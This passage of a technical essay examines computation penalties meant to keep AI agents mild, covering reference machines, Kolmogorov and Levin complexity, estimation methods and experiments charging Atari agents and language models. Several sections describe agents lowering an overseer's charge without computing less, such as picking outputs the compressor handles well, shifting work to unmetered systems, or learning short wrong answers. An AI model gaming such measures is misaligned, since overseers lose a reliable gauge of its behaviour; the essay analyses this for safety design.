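Bauwens and colleagues suggest checking whether a statement would still hold if every complexity shifted by a bounded amount. "K is not computable" passes, because nobody can compute K even to within a constant. "The complexity of this string is even" fails, because all plain complexities are even on some universal machines and odd on others. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that researchers in the field usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. That approach doesn't work for a penalty, because the agent needs an actual number. For any two different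 outputs, someone can use Müller's trick to build a machine on which whichever one they choose is simpler.

### Small machines, averages and panels

One natural choice is a very small machine, which has little room for a hidden planner. John Tromp built a universal program of only 425 bits in combinatory logic, a minimal programming language. He could also replace some of the theory's unspecified constants with numbers. For example, the bound on the complexity of a pair of strings in terms of the complexities of its parts has a constant of 1,876 bits on this machine.

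That is still much larger than the gap between A and B. Levin proposed a specific machine and thought some version of it might bring the constants down to tens of bits, while Chaitin proposed one based on LISP. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of either. Bauwens and colleagues also prove that the stricter of the two usual definitions of a universal machine allows exactly the same plain complexity functions as the looser one, so adding formal requirements doesn't narrow the choice much.

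How small a machine is depends on the language used to describe it, although a large planner would presumably need a long description in most languages that weren't designed to contain it. A simple dogma would need only a short one, so choosing a small machine doesn't necessarily rule out Leike and Hutter's construction. Small machines can also be very slow, which changes the length-to-time ratio.

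*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine and give it interpreters for the languages they prefer. The machine would be a "Schelling point", a choice that people can settle on because it stands out. In a computation penalty, the interpreter would be part of the background information y that the agent gets without penalty. Somebody still has to choose the interpreter, but anyone can then check whether it contains a "maximize" instruction.

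Müller tried to avoid the choice by averaging over all universal machines. His idea was that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single 1, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because the imitating program has to contain s. Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine behaves like another machine, which runs any program as the previous one would run it with that bit added to the front. If the share of time the process spends on each machine converged, that share could be the machine's weight, and U_bad would get very little.

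The process doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of different universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The chance of staying on the chain forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

So the process can wander off and never return, and in the long run every machine's share of the time goes to zero.

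Restricting the process to certain sets of machines produces well-defined weights. But a designer can apply the same reversible recoding to the output of every machine in any such set. The resulting set works equally well and may assign different probabilities to the same strings. Müller compares this to renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concludes that the same ambiguity will affect every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

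*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as using a single one. A designer who picks the weights for this average by hand is therefore still choosing a machine.

Testing the penalty on several machines is less ambitious but probably more useful. The designer takes tasks with a known mild solution and a known extreme one, and checks whether the mild solution gets the lower penalty on every machine. For A and B, the Kt penalty fails this test on two of the six machines in the table above.

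The designer can also use the test to find a way to repair the penalty. If the designer charges two bits per doubling of runtime instead of one, B has the lower charge on all six machines, and still does if an instruction shortens A by ten bits on the original machine. The smallest margin is two bits, on the machine that takes √t steps. No finite panel can rule out every bad machine, but the designer can at least avoid a penalty that depends on a margin of two bits.

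### The agent's own hardware

The agent's own computer is the obvious choice if the charge is meant to limit the computation the agent uses. The meter can then count processor cycles directly instead of calculating how long a program would take on an imaginary machine. Even on a fixed machine, the charge for a task can't always be based on its fastest program, because by Blum's speedup theorem some functions have no fastest program.

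One drawback is that the penalty changes whenever the hardware does. A graphics processor may multiply two small matrices in one instruction that replaces hundreds of ordinary ones. If each instruction counts as one step, moving the agent to the new chip greatly reduces the penalty for some kinds of search, even if λ stays the same.

In *Additively efficient universal computers*, Dewey (2014) argues that this dependence could largely disappear in the distant future. A sufficiently flexible machine could imitate another computer by building a copy of it and passing the copy the input. Building the copy would take a fixed amount of time, and the copy would then run at full speed. Dewey says that no present-day computer is flexible enough to do this, and that computers will continue to differ in efficiency by up to a polynomial factor for some time.

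Even a fixed delay can change which program has the lower charge when the charge is logarithmic in runtime. If the construction takes 2^20 steps, B's runtime term rises from 10 bits to 20 and A's barely changes, so A now has the lower total charge, as in the last row of the table. With a linear charge, the delay would add the same amount to both programs' totals and leave their order unchanged.

### When the world is faster than the machine

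Some processes happen quickly in nature but take a very long time to simulate. The most straightforward way to simulate n two-state quantum particles is to track 2^n numbers. Each additional particle doubles the work, so it adds about one bit to the Kt-cost. The machine has to update about 10^15 numbers at every step for 50 particles, and about 2 × 10^90 for 300, although the physical process may take only a microsecond.

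This matters most when the designer charges the agent's world-models. Under the Kt-based prior, an exact model of 300 such particles would be charged about 300 bits for its runtime. A fast approximation could be 200 bits longer and still start with a weight about 2^100 times as large. If the approximation is good, that may be harmless or even useful. But the agent will also prefer fast models that are wrong in ways its observations haven't yet revealed, and it may need a lot of data to overcome the difference in starting weight.

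The designer could use a quantum computer as the reference machine, which can generally simulate such particles in polynomial time. But then the charge would no longer match the work of an agent that runs on ordinary chips. A calculation that takes the agent 2^50 steps might take the reference machine a few thousand, and an agent charged for only a few thousand steps would have little reason to avoid the calculation.

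Lowering β, the number of bits charged per doubling of runtime, also reduces the penalty on accurate models of slow-to-simulate physics. With β at 0.01, the exact model of 300 particles is charged only three bits. But a world-model that wastes a trillion steps is then charged only 0.4 bits, so the prior again ranks programs almost entirely by length.

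## Estimating a cost that cannot be computed exactly

Once a designer has chosen a formula and a reference machine, every output has a definite cost. If the formula is Kolmogorov complexity, K, no algorithm can compute that cost for every output. Kt is computable, but the obvious algorithm takes far too long. In either case the designer has to charge an estimate, and an agent may find it easier to lower the estimate than to compute less.

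### Why no program computes K

Suppose somebody had a calculator, a program that returned the K of any string. They could add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose K is at least a million. If the calculator and the loop take up 10,000 bits and the number one million adds about 29, then a program of about 10,029 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the calculator can't exist. Making the calculator longer doesn't help, because the loop can use a larger number, and a number n adds only about log n bits.

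The argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described in fewer than twenty words", a phrase which itself describes that number in twelve words. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves the stronger result that an algorithm that never gives a wrong value for a string's complexity can give values for only finitely many strings.

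An overseer can still find upper bounds on K(x). It can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps, note the length of the shortest one that has printed x, and repeat with a larger t. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but the overseer has no general way to tell when it has, since that would make K computable. Vitányi adds that for any time limit and any margin of error, the estimate is too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

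Lower bounds are much harder to get. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) connects K with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Chaitin showed that a consistent formal theory can't prove that any particular string's K is above a certain limit, which is roughly the complexity of the theory itself. If the theory could prove that some string has a K above a million, a short program could search the theory's proofs until it found such a proof and then print the string, so the string's K would actually be less than a million.

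An overseer can therefore prove that a charge should be at most 500 bits by producing a 500-bit program. But they can't prove that a particular output should carry a charge of a million bits, even though almost every two-million-bit output should.

### Kt is computable, but slowly

Adding the logarithm of runtime to program length makes the search finite. Any string of n bits has a program that stores the string and prints it, at a Kt-cost of about n + log n plus overhead. Programs with a higher Kt-cost can't affect the minimum, so each program needs to run for only a limited time.

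Levin search runs programs in phases. By the end of phase i, every program with a Kt-cost of at most i has finished. If x hasn't appeared by then, Kt(x) is greater than i, a kind of lower bound that an overseer can't get for K.

For an n-bit string, the search takes fewer than 2^(k+1) steps, where k is n + log n rounded up. Ignoring the overhead, a 40-bit string takes up to 2^47 steps, or 39 hours at a billion steps per second. A 60-bit string takes up to 2^67 steps, or about 4,700 years. The three numbers whose cubes sum to 42 take 171 bits to write down, and finding their Kt this way could take up to 2^180 steps.

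There may be a faster method, since nobody has proved that Kt can't be computed in polynomial time. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, list the question as a longstanding open problem. Lu and Oliveira give two reasons to doubt that a faster method exists: an algorithm seems to need an exhaustive search over programs, and even checking whether one program prints x can take exponential time.

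The strongest result for Kt itself is much weaker. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that no deterministic algorithm can decide in linear time, for every string x and number k, whether Kt(x) is at most k. On machines that can simulate one another with a constant slowdown, such as random-access machines, quadratic time isn't enough either. This leaves a large gap between n² and 2^n.

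Researchers have proved more about variants of Kt. Lu and Oliveira report that rKt, the version for randomized programs, is hard to estimate even very roughly. No randomized polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell n-bit strings with an rKt of at most √n from those with an rKt of at least n − 1. For million-bit strings, these thresholds are 1,000 and 999,999 bits. The 2026 paper by Goldberg, Hu and colleagues studies programs that may guess, as long as every guess leads them to output x or report failure. Computing this variant takes exponential time, at least 2^(εn) steps for some constant ε > 0.

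A hard cap on runtime doesn't make the estimate easy. K^t is the version of K with runtime capped at t. Lu and Oliveira describe a theorem by Liu and Pass that, when t is a fixed polynomial, estimating K^t for random strings is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography depends on them.

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, and held that this takes time exponential in n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

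2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. With a million variables and a constant of one, the exponent is still about 970,000. This is far from polynomial time, so the refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions. The results on Kt, rKt and guessing programs need no unproved assumption at all, an advantage that *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) stresses in its own discussion of the refutations.

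Some other hardness results did assume the hypothesis, but Brunner and colleagues show that many of them still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker conjecture from 1990.

### How long the speed priors take

A speed prior is a sum over infinitely many programs, so a predictor has to stop adding at some point. Filan and colleagues run the phases of FAST, the algorithm behind Schmidhuber's speed prior, and stop when the remaining programs can contribute at most a fraction ε of the total.

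In Schmidhuber's prior, everything after phase k contributes at most 2^(-k). A program that stores an n-bit string and prints it contributes roughly 2^(-2n), because length counts twice. So about 2n phases, plus a few more for accuracy, are enough to estimate the prior, and the total time is exponential in n.

The Kt-based variant counts length only once, so long programs matter more. There are 2^(k+1) strings of k + 1 bits, each with a length weight of 2^(-(k+1)), and a program needs only k + 1 steps to read them. In the worst case, these programs together contribute 1/(k+1), which shrinks slowly as k grows. The predictor then needs around 2 × 2^n / ε phases. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the total time is doubly exponential.

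Suppose x is 10 bits long and ε is 0.1. If we ignore polynomial factors, estimating Schmidhuber's prior takes 24 phases and about 770 million steps, or less than a second on an ordinary computer. Estimating the Kt-based variant takes 20,480 phases and about 2^20,495 steps.

Both calculations describe one method, and better ones may exist. But Filan and colleagues prove that no method can approximate either prior in polynomial time. They do this by constructing a sequence that contradicts every prediction:

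1. Suppose some algorithm approximates the Kt-based prior closely in polynomial time.
2. Start with an empty sequence. At each step, use the algorithm to find which next bit the prior considers more likely, and append the other one.
3. A short program can carry out this procedure, and it prints the first n bits in polynomial time.
4. On any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, a predictor based on the prior makes at most on the order of log n errors.
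5. On this sequence it is wrong every time, so it makes n errors. For large n that is a contradiction, and the algorithm can't exist.

Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long and takes n³ steps. The number of errors can't exceed the program's Kt-cost, which is 1,000 + 3 log n, or about 1,033 when n is 2,000. But the predictor has made 2,000 errors by then. Approximation changes these figures a little but doesn't remove the contradiction. For Schmidhuber's prior the limit is 2,000 + 3 log n, so the contradiction appears at a slightly larger n.

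Any predictor that runs in polynomial time can be fooled in this way, whatever its prior. An opponent with a copy of an agent's predictor could do this by always choosing the outcome to which the predictor gives a lower probability.

The priors are easier to compute for simple data. If a program prints the observations in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues can compute Schmidhuber's prior for those observations in polynomial time and the Kt-based variant in exponential time. However, the polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of the program p that prints the observations. For a 40-bit program, this factor is 2^80, or about 10^24. Choosing between the priors is also difficult, because the Kt-based variant has the better guarantee for noisy data but is apparently much harder to compute.

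### A conservation law for finding programs

An overseer who can't find the shortest program might settle for a fairly short one. *The program is still there* studies how hard it is to find one with a search guided only by a score, such as the number of symbols a candidate program reproduces correctly. Levin search is one such search.

In the paper's model, a program has a fixed skeleton with blanks, called fields, to fill in. A field might specify an operation or the register it reads from. The "coupling width" κ is the largest number of fields that must all change together before the score changes. If each field has d possible values and m combinations of the coupled fields improve the score, the search must in the worst case score a number of candidates on the order of

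(d − 1)^κ / m

The score stays the same until every coupled field differs from its starting value, so partial changes give the search no feedback. With eight registers to choose from, each field has seven alternatives to its starting value. Ten coupled fields therefore give 7^10, or about 280 million, candidates, only one of which improves the score.

A search that reads the data can avoid this. In one example, each of 40 fields contains a hidden binary digit, and every wrong combination scores zero. A search that uses only the score needs about 5.5 × 10^11 tries on average. A method that examines the first output term recovers all 40 digits with a few arithmetic operations per digit.

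The conservation law limits how much advance knowledge can help a search by score. If somebody reformulates the problem so that fewer fields are coupled, then

K(reformulation) + log(candidates still to score) ≥ c × K(s) − a term of order log N

where s is the target sequence, N is its length, and c is log(d − 1)/log d. For a catalog of 54 operations, c is 0.995. Each bit of knowledge therefore saves at most one bit of search. If the shortest program is 100 bits long and the reformulation takes 60 bits to describe, at least 39.5 bits of search remain, or about 8 × 10^11 candidates, ignoring the last term.

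The conditions for this law are strict:

- The score records only whether the whole target is correct.
- Exactly one program in the search space generates the target, and describing it takes as many bits as picking one candidate from the whole space.
- The program's control structure and its choice of registers take few bits to describe.
- The reformulation has polynomial size and preserves the score, the coupling and the single correct answer.

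The law may not apply to tasks that give partial credit, as many real tasks do. The bound on coupled fields holds without these conditions. Neither result uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although some earlier bounds on related search problems did.

The paper also tests a search system called OMNIS on 3,914 number sequences, for ten minutes each. The paper counts a success only if the program OMNIS finds is shorter than the terms it was given and predicts terms it has not seen. OMNIS succeeded on 2,383 sequences, or 61%, but many were duplicates. It solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. Its most striking success was on Rule 30, a simple grid process with chaotic output. From 375 bits of that output, OMNIS found a 74.5-bit program that correctly predicted the next 125 bits.

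All but six searches either succeeded well before the time limit or reached it. According to the paper, this is consistent with an exponential barrier. But within each of the four largest families of programs, running time depended only weakly on program length. Longer programs took more time overall mostly because OMNIS didn't try the methods that find them until later. The experiments therefore don't measure how much each added bit lengthens the search.

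If one-way functions exist, then for any polynomial-time method there is a family of sequences that all have short, fast programs, but the method fails to find such a program for almost all of them. This may be the most important result for an overseer, because it means some outputs will always look much more complex than they are.

### What an estimate rewards

Practical estimates of K and Kt are usually upper bounds, so they overcharge. They overcharge some plans more than others, which can change the agent's choice between plans. Suppose a 200-bit program generates a 10,000-bit output whose pattern the overseer can't detect, while another output consists of 5,000 patternless bits. K is about 200 bits for the first output and 5,000 for the second, but the overseer charges 10,000 bits for the first and 5,000 for the second. An agent that learns from these charges will favor outputs that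 the overseer can compress.

The charge also changes whenever the overseer gets better at compression. If a new compressor reduces the second output from 5,000 bits to 3,000, the charge falls by 40% even though the agent behaves the same way. The designer would then have to set λ again.

A worse problem arises if the agent can submit its own description of its output. Each bit it saves lowers the charge by λ, so it has a reason to search for a shorter description. With a 10,000-bit output and a λ of 0.001, an agent could lower its charge by almost 9.9 by finding a 100-bit program for the output. If the charge ignores the computation spent on that search, it rewards the agent for using more computation, which it was meant to limit.

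Basing the charge on Kt doesn't remove this incentive. If program A (12 bits, 2^40 steps) and program B (40 bits, 2^10 steps) produce the same output, submitting B instead of A lowers the Kt-cost from 52 bits to 50, but finding B by Levin search could take almost 2^51 steps.

An overseer can remove the direct reward by ignoring the agent's descriptions and always using the same compressor with the same time limit, but the agent can still learn which outputs that compressor handles well. Charging for every step the agent takes, including its search for descriptions, works better. At 10^-9 per step, a search of 2^51 steps would add more than two million to the penalty.

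An overseer who charges for the program that actually ran avoids most of these difficulties, because they can count its bits and steps directly without searching over alternative programs. But an agent that writes its own code can still shorten a program by compressing it and decompressing it at runtime, so the designer has to decide whether to measure the compressed or the decompressed code.

### File compressors, description lengths and operation counts

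The simplest estimate of K is the size of the output after ordinary file compression. Vitányi defends this for natural data, assuming they contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds and no complicated mathematical constructs, such as the digits of π. An agent's output may well violate that assumption. For example, a pseudorandom generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look patternless. The K of the result is at most the combined length of the seed and the generator, perhaps a few thousand bits, but the compressed file will still be about a million bits long.

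Compressors also fail on very short strings, and an agent's action may be only a few bytes long. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) describes an alternative called the coding theorem method. It runs many small Turing machines and counts how often each string appears, on the theory that simple strings appear more often. It then estimates K as the negative logarithm of that frequency.

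Vitányi objects that the theorem behind this method holds only up to an unknown constant. He expects the constant to be much larger than 100 bits, while the strings in the experiments probably have a complexity below 20 bits. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), which uses the method, acknowledges that the choice of machine adds another uncertainty of unknown size. The estimates might still rank short strings sensibly, but they are too uncertain for a designer to add to a runtime charge as numbers of bits.

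Minimum description length avoids searching all programs by choosing a family of models in advance. The charge is the number of bits needed to specify a model plus the number needed to encode the output with it. Goldberg and colleagues explain in their survey that an outcome to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in about log(1/p) bits. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so the charge for a 200-token plan whose tokens each have a probability of 1/4 would be 400 bits, plus the bits for the model.

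This charge measures how predictable the plan is, which may have little to do with how much computation produced it. An agent could search for a year and then write an ordinary sentence. If the probabilities come from the agent's own network, training could lower the charge just by making the network more confident. Using a separate, fixed model is safer, although the agent may still learn to phrase its plans in ways to which that model assigns high probability.

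Vitányi mentions a more rigorous approach by Bloem and colleagues, in which an algorithm estimates K for data that come from a specified class of models. The probability that the estimate is off by more than k bits falls exponentially with k. But they don't supply concrete classes to use, and an agent's outputs need not fit one.

Operation counts measure a program's runtime but not its length. They would reveal a year-long search that a compressor or a description length would miss, but not a large stored table or a very long program. For a typical language model, the count gives little information beyond the number of tokens, because each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. A network with ten billion weights uses about 20 billion operations per token, whether or not the token is useful.

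| Stand-in | What it misses | How an agent could lower it without computing less |
|---|---|---|
| File compressor | Runtime, and patterns that take real computation to find | Choose outputs the compressor handles well |
| Coding theorem method | Runtime, and an unknown constant that may exceed the estimate | Choose strings that small machines often print |
| Minimum description length | Runtime, and patterns outside the chosen models | Choose outputs the model considers likely |
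| Operation count | Program length, and work outside the meter | Move work to an unmetered system |

A designer could approximate a charge like Kt by adding the logarithm of an operation count to a description length, but errors in the length can be much larger. Counting twice as many operations as the agent performed adds one bit to the charge, while a poor compressor can add thousands. Since A and B differ by only two bits under Kt, ranking them correctly would require an unusually accurate measure of length.

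## Charging the agent in its objective

After choosing a formula, a machine and an estimate, a designer still has to decide where to apply the charge. The most direct place is the agent's own objective. How much this restrains the agent depends on whether the charge covers its search for a program or only the program it ends up running.

### The ticket machine

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment imagines a slot machine that prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1 each time the player pays c. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. Each ticket represents a plan, the number on it represents the plan's utility, and c represents the computation needed to find and evaluate one more plan.

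Let m be the best ticket so far. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − m, and when it does, it is better by (1 − m)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − m)²/2, and the player should stop once c is at least that much, which means once

m ≥ 1 − √(2c)

To decide whether to buy another ticket, the agent only needs to consider the next one. The best ticket so far can only improve, so if the next one isn't worth its price, no later one will be.

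At a price of 0.005, the player stops at the first ticket worth 0.9 or more. That takes ten tickets on average, which cost 0.05 in total. At a price of 0.08, the threshold is 0.6, and two or three tickets are usually enough. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy any.

A player who maximizes net winnings therefore behaves like a satisficer, even though nobody programmed a threshold. Kinniment suggests that such an agent might be stable when it reflects on its own design, because it already maximizes its utility and doesn't depend on a special style of optimization.

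Ordinary satisficing has the drawback that extreme plans also meet the threshold. The price helps with this, because it limits how many plans the agent looks at. Suppose that one plan in a million is extreme, and that these plans also have the highest utilities, as a plan to post guards around the pink car might:

| Price of a ticket | Threshold | Average number of plans examined | Chance that the chosen plan is extreme |
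|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 × 10^-9 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 × 10^-13 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | certain |

This is about the best case for a computation penalty, and it depends on the agent considering plans in random order. An agent that thinks of the extreme plans first will choose one at any charge in the table. The model also assumes that the agent knows how utilities are distributed and that the charge is the same for each plan it considers. If the charge were on the logarithm of runtime, each plan would add less to it than the one before, so the threshold would rise as the search went on.

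The charge may even lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment describes an agent that has to solve a series of increasingly hard puzzles and can go back to check its answers. At some point, the charge for more checking exceeds the gain, and the agent does best to use as little computation as possible from then on. If the puzzles are too hard or the charge is too high, that point comes at the start.

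### Machine games

The player of the ticket machine has no opponents. *Algorithmic Rationality* gives the general form of Halpern and Pass's model, a machine game in which each player chooses a Turing machine that turns some private information into an action. A player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of all the machines, such as their size or runtime. Halpern and Pass don't discuss Kt, but a Kt-cost rounded up to a whole number would fit their definition of complexity.

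Their first example is the one-player prime number game with a random odd number of n bits and new stakes. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. Otherwise, the player should do so only if it costs less than $1, because a correct answer earns just $1 more than giving up. If a reliable test takes n³ steps at a billionth of a dollar each, it costs $1 at 1,000 bits, and the player should give up on longer numbers.

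For much longer numbers, saying "not prime" without testing the number is better than giving up. This holds whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 1,002. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and among odd numbers of about 2,900 bits or more, fewer than 1 in 1,002 are prime. At 10,000 bits, the blind guess earns about $1.71 on average and loses $1,000 roughly once in 3,500 games. In this game, charging for computation therefore leads the agent to take the safe option only in a middle range of lengths. Above that range, the agent guesses and risks the $1,000 loss.

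With more than one player, a charge can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a small charge ε for choosing at random. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. But whatever strategy the opponent uses, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the charge, so neither player will randomize. When both players use fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium, however small ε is.

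A charge on runtime can also leave the game without an equilibrium. In another version of the game, the first 10,000 steps are free, but no machine can turn a limited number of fair coin tosses into a probability of exactly 1/3, because every probability it can produce is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. *Algorithmic Rationality* proves that an equilibrium exists if the players choose from a finite set of machines, randomizing among them is free, and all the relevant quantities are computable. Players who have only coin tosses can still come very close to 1/3 if they toss twice, assign three of the four results to the three moves, and toss twice again after the fourth. After 10,000 tosses, the chance of still having no move is 4^(-5,000). For a designer, the missing equilibrium mostly makes it hard to predict how several charged agents will settle down, if they do.

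Charges can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator loses 5. If they play a known number of rounds and computation is free, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. A charge for memory can change this. The strategy "tit for tat" starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, which the game displays, so it needs no memory. The best response to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires counting rounds. If the players discount each round by 10% relative to the one before, a gain of 2 in round 50 is worth about 0.01, so a memory charge of 0.011 is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium.

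In this case, a charge on the program's size removes an exploit that a charge on runtime might miss. But Halpern and Pass point out that, for any computable strategy, some choice of charges in this framework makes that strategy the best. So the fact that some charge produces cooperation is no evidence that a charge chosen for other reasons will do so.

### Choosing the program is not free

A machine game charges players for the machine they use but not for working out which machine to use. *Algorithmic Rationality* states this assumption and defends it for players with enough experience to know how all the machines behave. For an agent in a new situation, the assumption leaves out most of the computation that the charge was supposed to limit.

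The prime number game shows how much work the assumption can hide. If the player picks a machine after seeing the number, the best choice is a machine that prints the right answer without calculating anything. Running it takes almost no computation, because all the work is in determining which of two trivial machines to pick. *Algorithmic Rationality* avoids this problem by having the player choose a machine before seeing the number.

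Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, instead let the agent be uncertain about mathematics. The agent can assign some probability to a number being prime even if it isn't, and to a machine finishing sooner than it really will. In their version of the game, a correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and running for more than 2^20 steps incurs a charge of 10, which cancels the reward for a late correct answer. An agent that is sure its machine gives correct answers, and thinks it will finish in time with probability q, expects to earn 10q from running it, so it runs the machine whenever q is above 0.1. The charge affects the agent's decision only through this forecast, so an agent that is too optimistic about its own speed will start computations that aren't worth the charge.

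Charging the agent for choosing its program as well leads to a regress. The agent needs another program to make that choice, and choosing that program also takes computation, so each new charge leaves one more choice uncharged. Halpern and Pass allow the complexity of a machine to include the difficulty of finding it, or a charge for switching away from a familiar machine, but they don't specify how large these charges should be.

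The length term in Kt already charges for finding the program by Levin search. Levin search is itself a fixed program that doesn't have to be chosen again for each task, so there is no further search to charge for.

Charging the agent for program length and runtime works only if the runtime includes the time needed to check the answer. The programs that print "prime" and "not prime" are both very short, so Levin search reaches them almost immediately, but it can't tell which is right without a test. Checking a 1,000-bit number with the n³ test adds about 30 bits to the Kt-cost. A meter that starts when the chosen program starts would record almost none of this. Rock-paper-scissors has no such test, because the best strategy depends on what the opponent does. The length term fits only an agent that uses Levin search.

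Another solution is to give the agent one starting program and charge for everything that program does, including deciding what to do next. Halpern and Pass discuss a player who plans a long computation and realizes partway through that the rest is unnecessary. In their model, a good machine already contains the rule for stopping early, so thinking about whether to stop is part of the same run and is charged with it. The starting program itself is not charged for. In practice it comes from training, and the experiments that follow all charge for what a network does but not for training it.

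### A charge per decision in Atari games

*Toward Agents that Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a charge for computation on 46 Atari games. The baseline is DQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the future score from each possible action. It makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times per second. The charged version, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to hold it, for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It uses almost no computation while it holds an action. The training procedure subtracts a fixed charge c from the game score for each decision, so the total charge is linear in the number of decisions.

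Scores differ greatly between games, so a single value of c wouldn't work. For each game, Orenstein and colleagues set c to DQN's average score per time step. They trained both agents for 40 million decisions and repeated each experiment ten times.

Compute DQN made 3.6 decisions per second on average, less than a third as many as DQN, and scored higher on 75% of the games. Its largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack. It also learned to vary how often it made decisions. In Pong, it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often while the ball was moving away. In Breakout, it decided less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks.

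The higher scores may not be due to the charge. An agent that holds its actions for longer sees more of the game in 40 million decisions, and Orenstein and colleagues also mention better exploration and more varied training data as possible causes. The comparison across all the games doesn't include an agent that could hold its actions but wasn't charged for its decisions, so it can't separate these effects.

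The evidence that the agent responds to the charge is stronger. In tests on three games, the charge c ranged from one-tenth to ten times its usual value. The agent made fewer decisions as the charge rose. This hardly affected the score in Pong, but a high charge lowered it in Breakout and Asterix. Breakout training also included a phase that resembles giving up. In the first million decisions, before the agent had learned to score, it halved its decision rate because deciding less often was the easiest way to lose less. The rate rose again once good play began to earn points.

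Charging the agent for computation does not make it mild in the sense of the pink car. An Atari score has no level at which the player ought to be satisfied, and the charged agent usually scored more points. A charge that makes each decision count for more could also make an agent better at pursuing an extreme goal.

### Charging language models by the token

A trained network's length is the same whatever it answers, so experiments with language models charge only for runtime, which they measure in tokens. They don't test the charge for program length, which Kt also includes.

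The main danger is that the model learns to give short wrong answers. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, prevent this by charging only for correct ones:

reward = 1 − α × s for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

Here s is between 0 and 1, and it increases with the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same problem. An answer of average length has an s of ½. When α is 0.1, that answer gets a reward of 0.95, and even the longest correct answer gets more than 0.9, so giving up never gets a higher reward than answering correctly.

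Training a model with seven billion weights with α at 0.1 shortened its answers to a standard set of mathematics problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, or by 30%, and lowered its accuracy by 1%. The savings were larger on easy school problems (about 50%) than on competition problems (16%). But answers to the two harder sets also became shorter with α at zero, so the charge can't account for all of the savings.

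Arora and Zanette also found that the training algorithm can cancel out the size of the length charge. Many algorithms rescale the rewards for each problem by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If all the sampled answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of the length charge, and the division removes α. When the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets a rescaled reward of √3, about 1.7, whether α is 0.4 or 0.004. When Arora and Zanette trained a model with this rescaling, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. A designer should therefore check that the training algorithm doesn't cancel out the chosen λ.

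Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the designer set a token budget B instead of a price. The reward for an answer of L tokens is

reward for the task − λ × (L − B)/B

if L exceeds B, and there is no charge otherwise. During training, λ rises when the average answer is over budget and falls when it is under. It also has an upper limit, so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, that limit is 1.

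The plain linear version keeps rewarding the model for each token it saves below the budget. Early in training, this led the model to give extremely short, useless answers. The model partly recovered, but it ended up less accurate than with the budget version and used more tokens per answer (3,281 against 2,119). The budget version is more stable, but it doesn't reward the model for stopping before it reaches the budget, which is a drawback if the aim is mildness.

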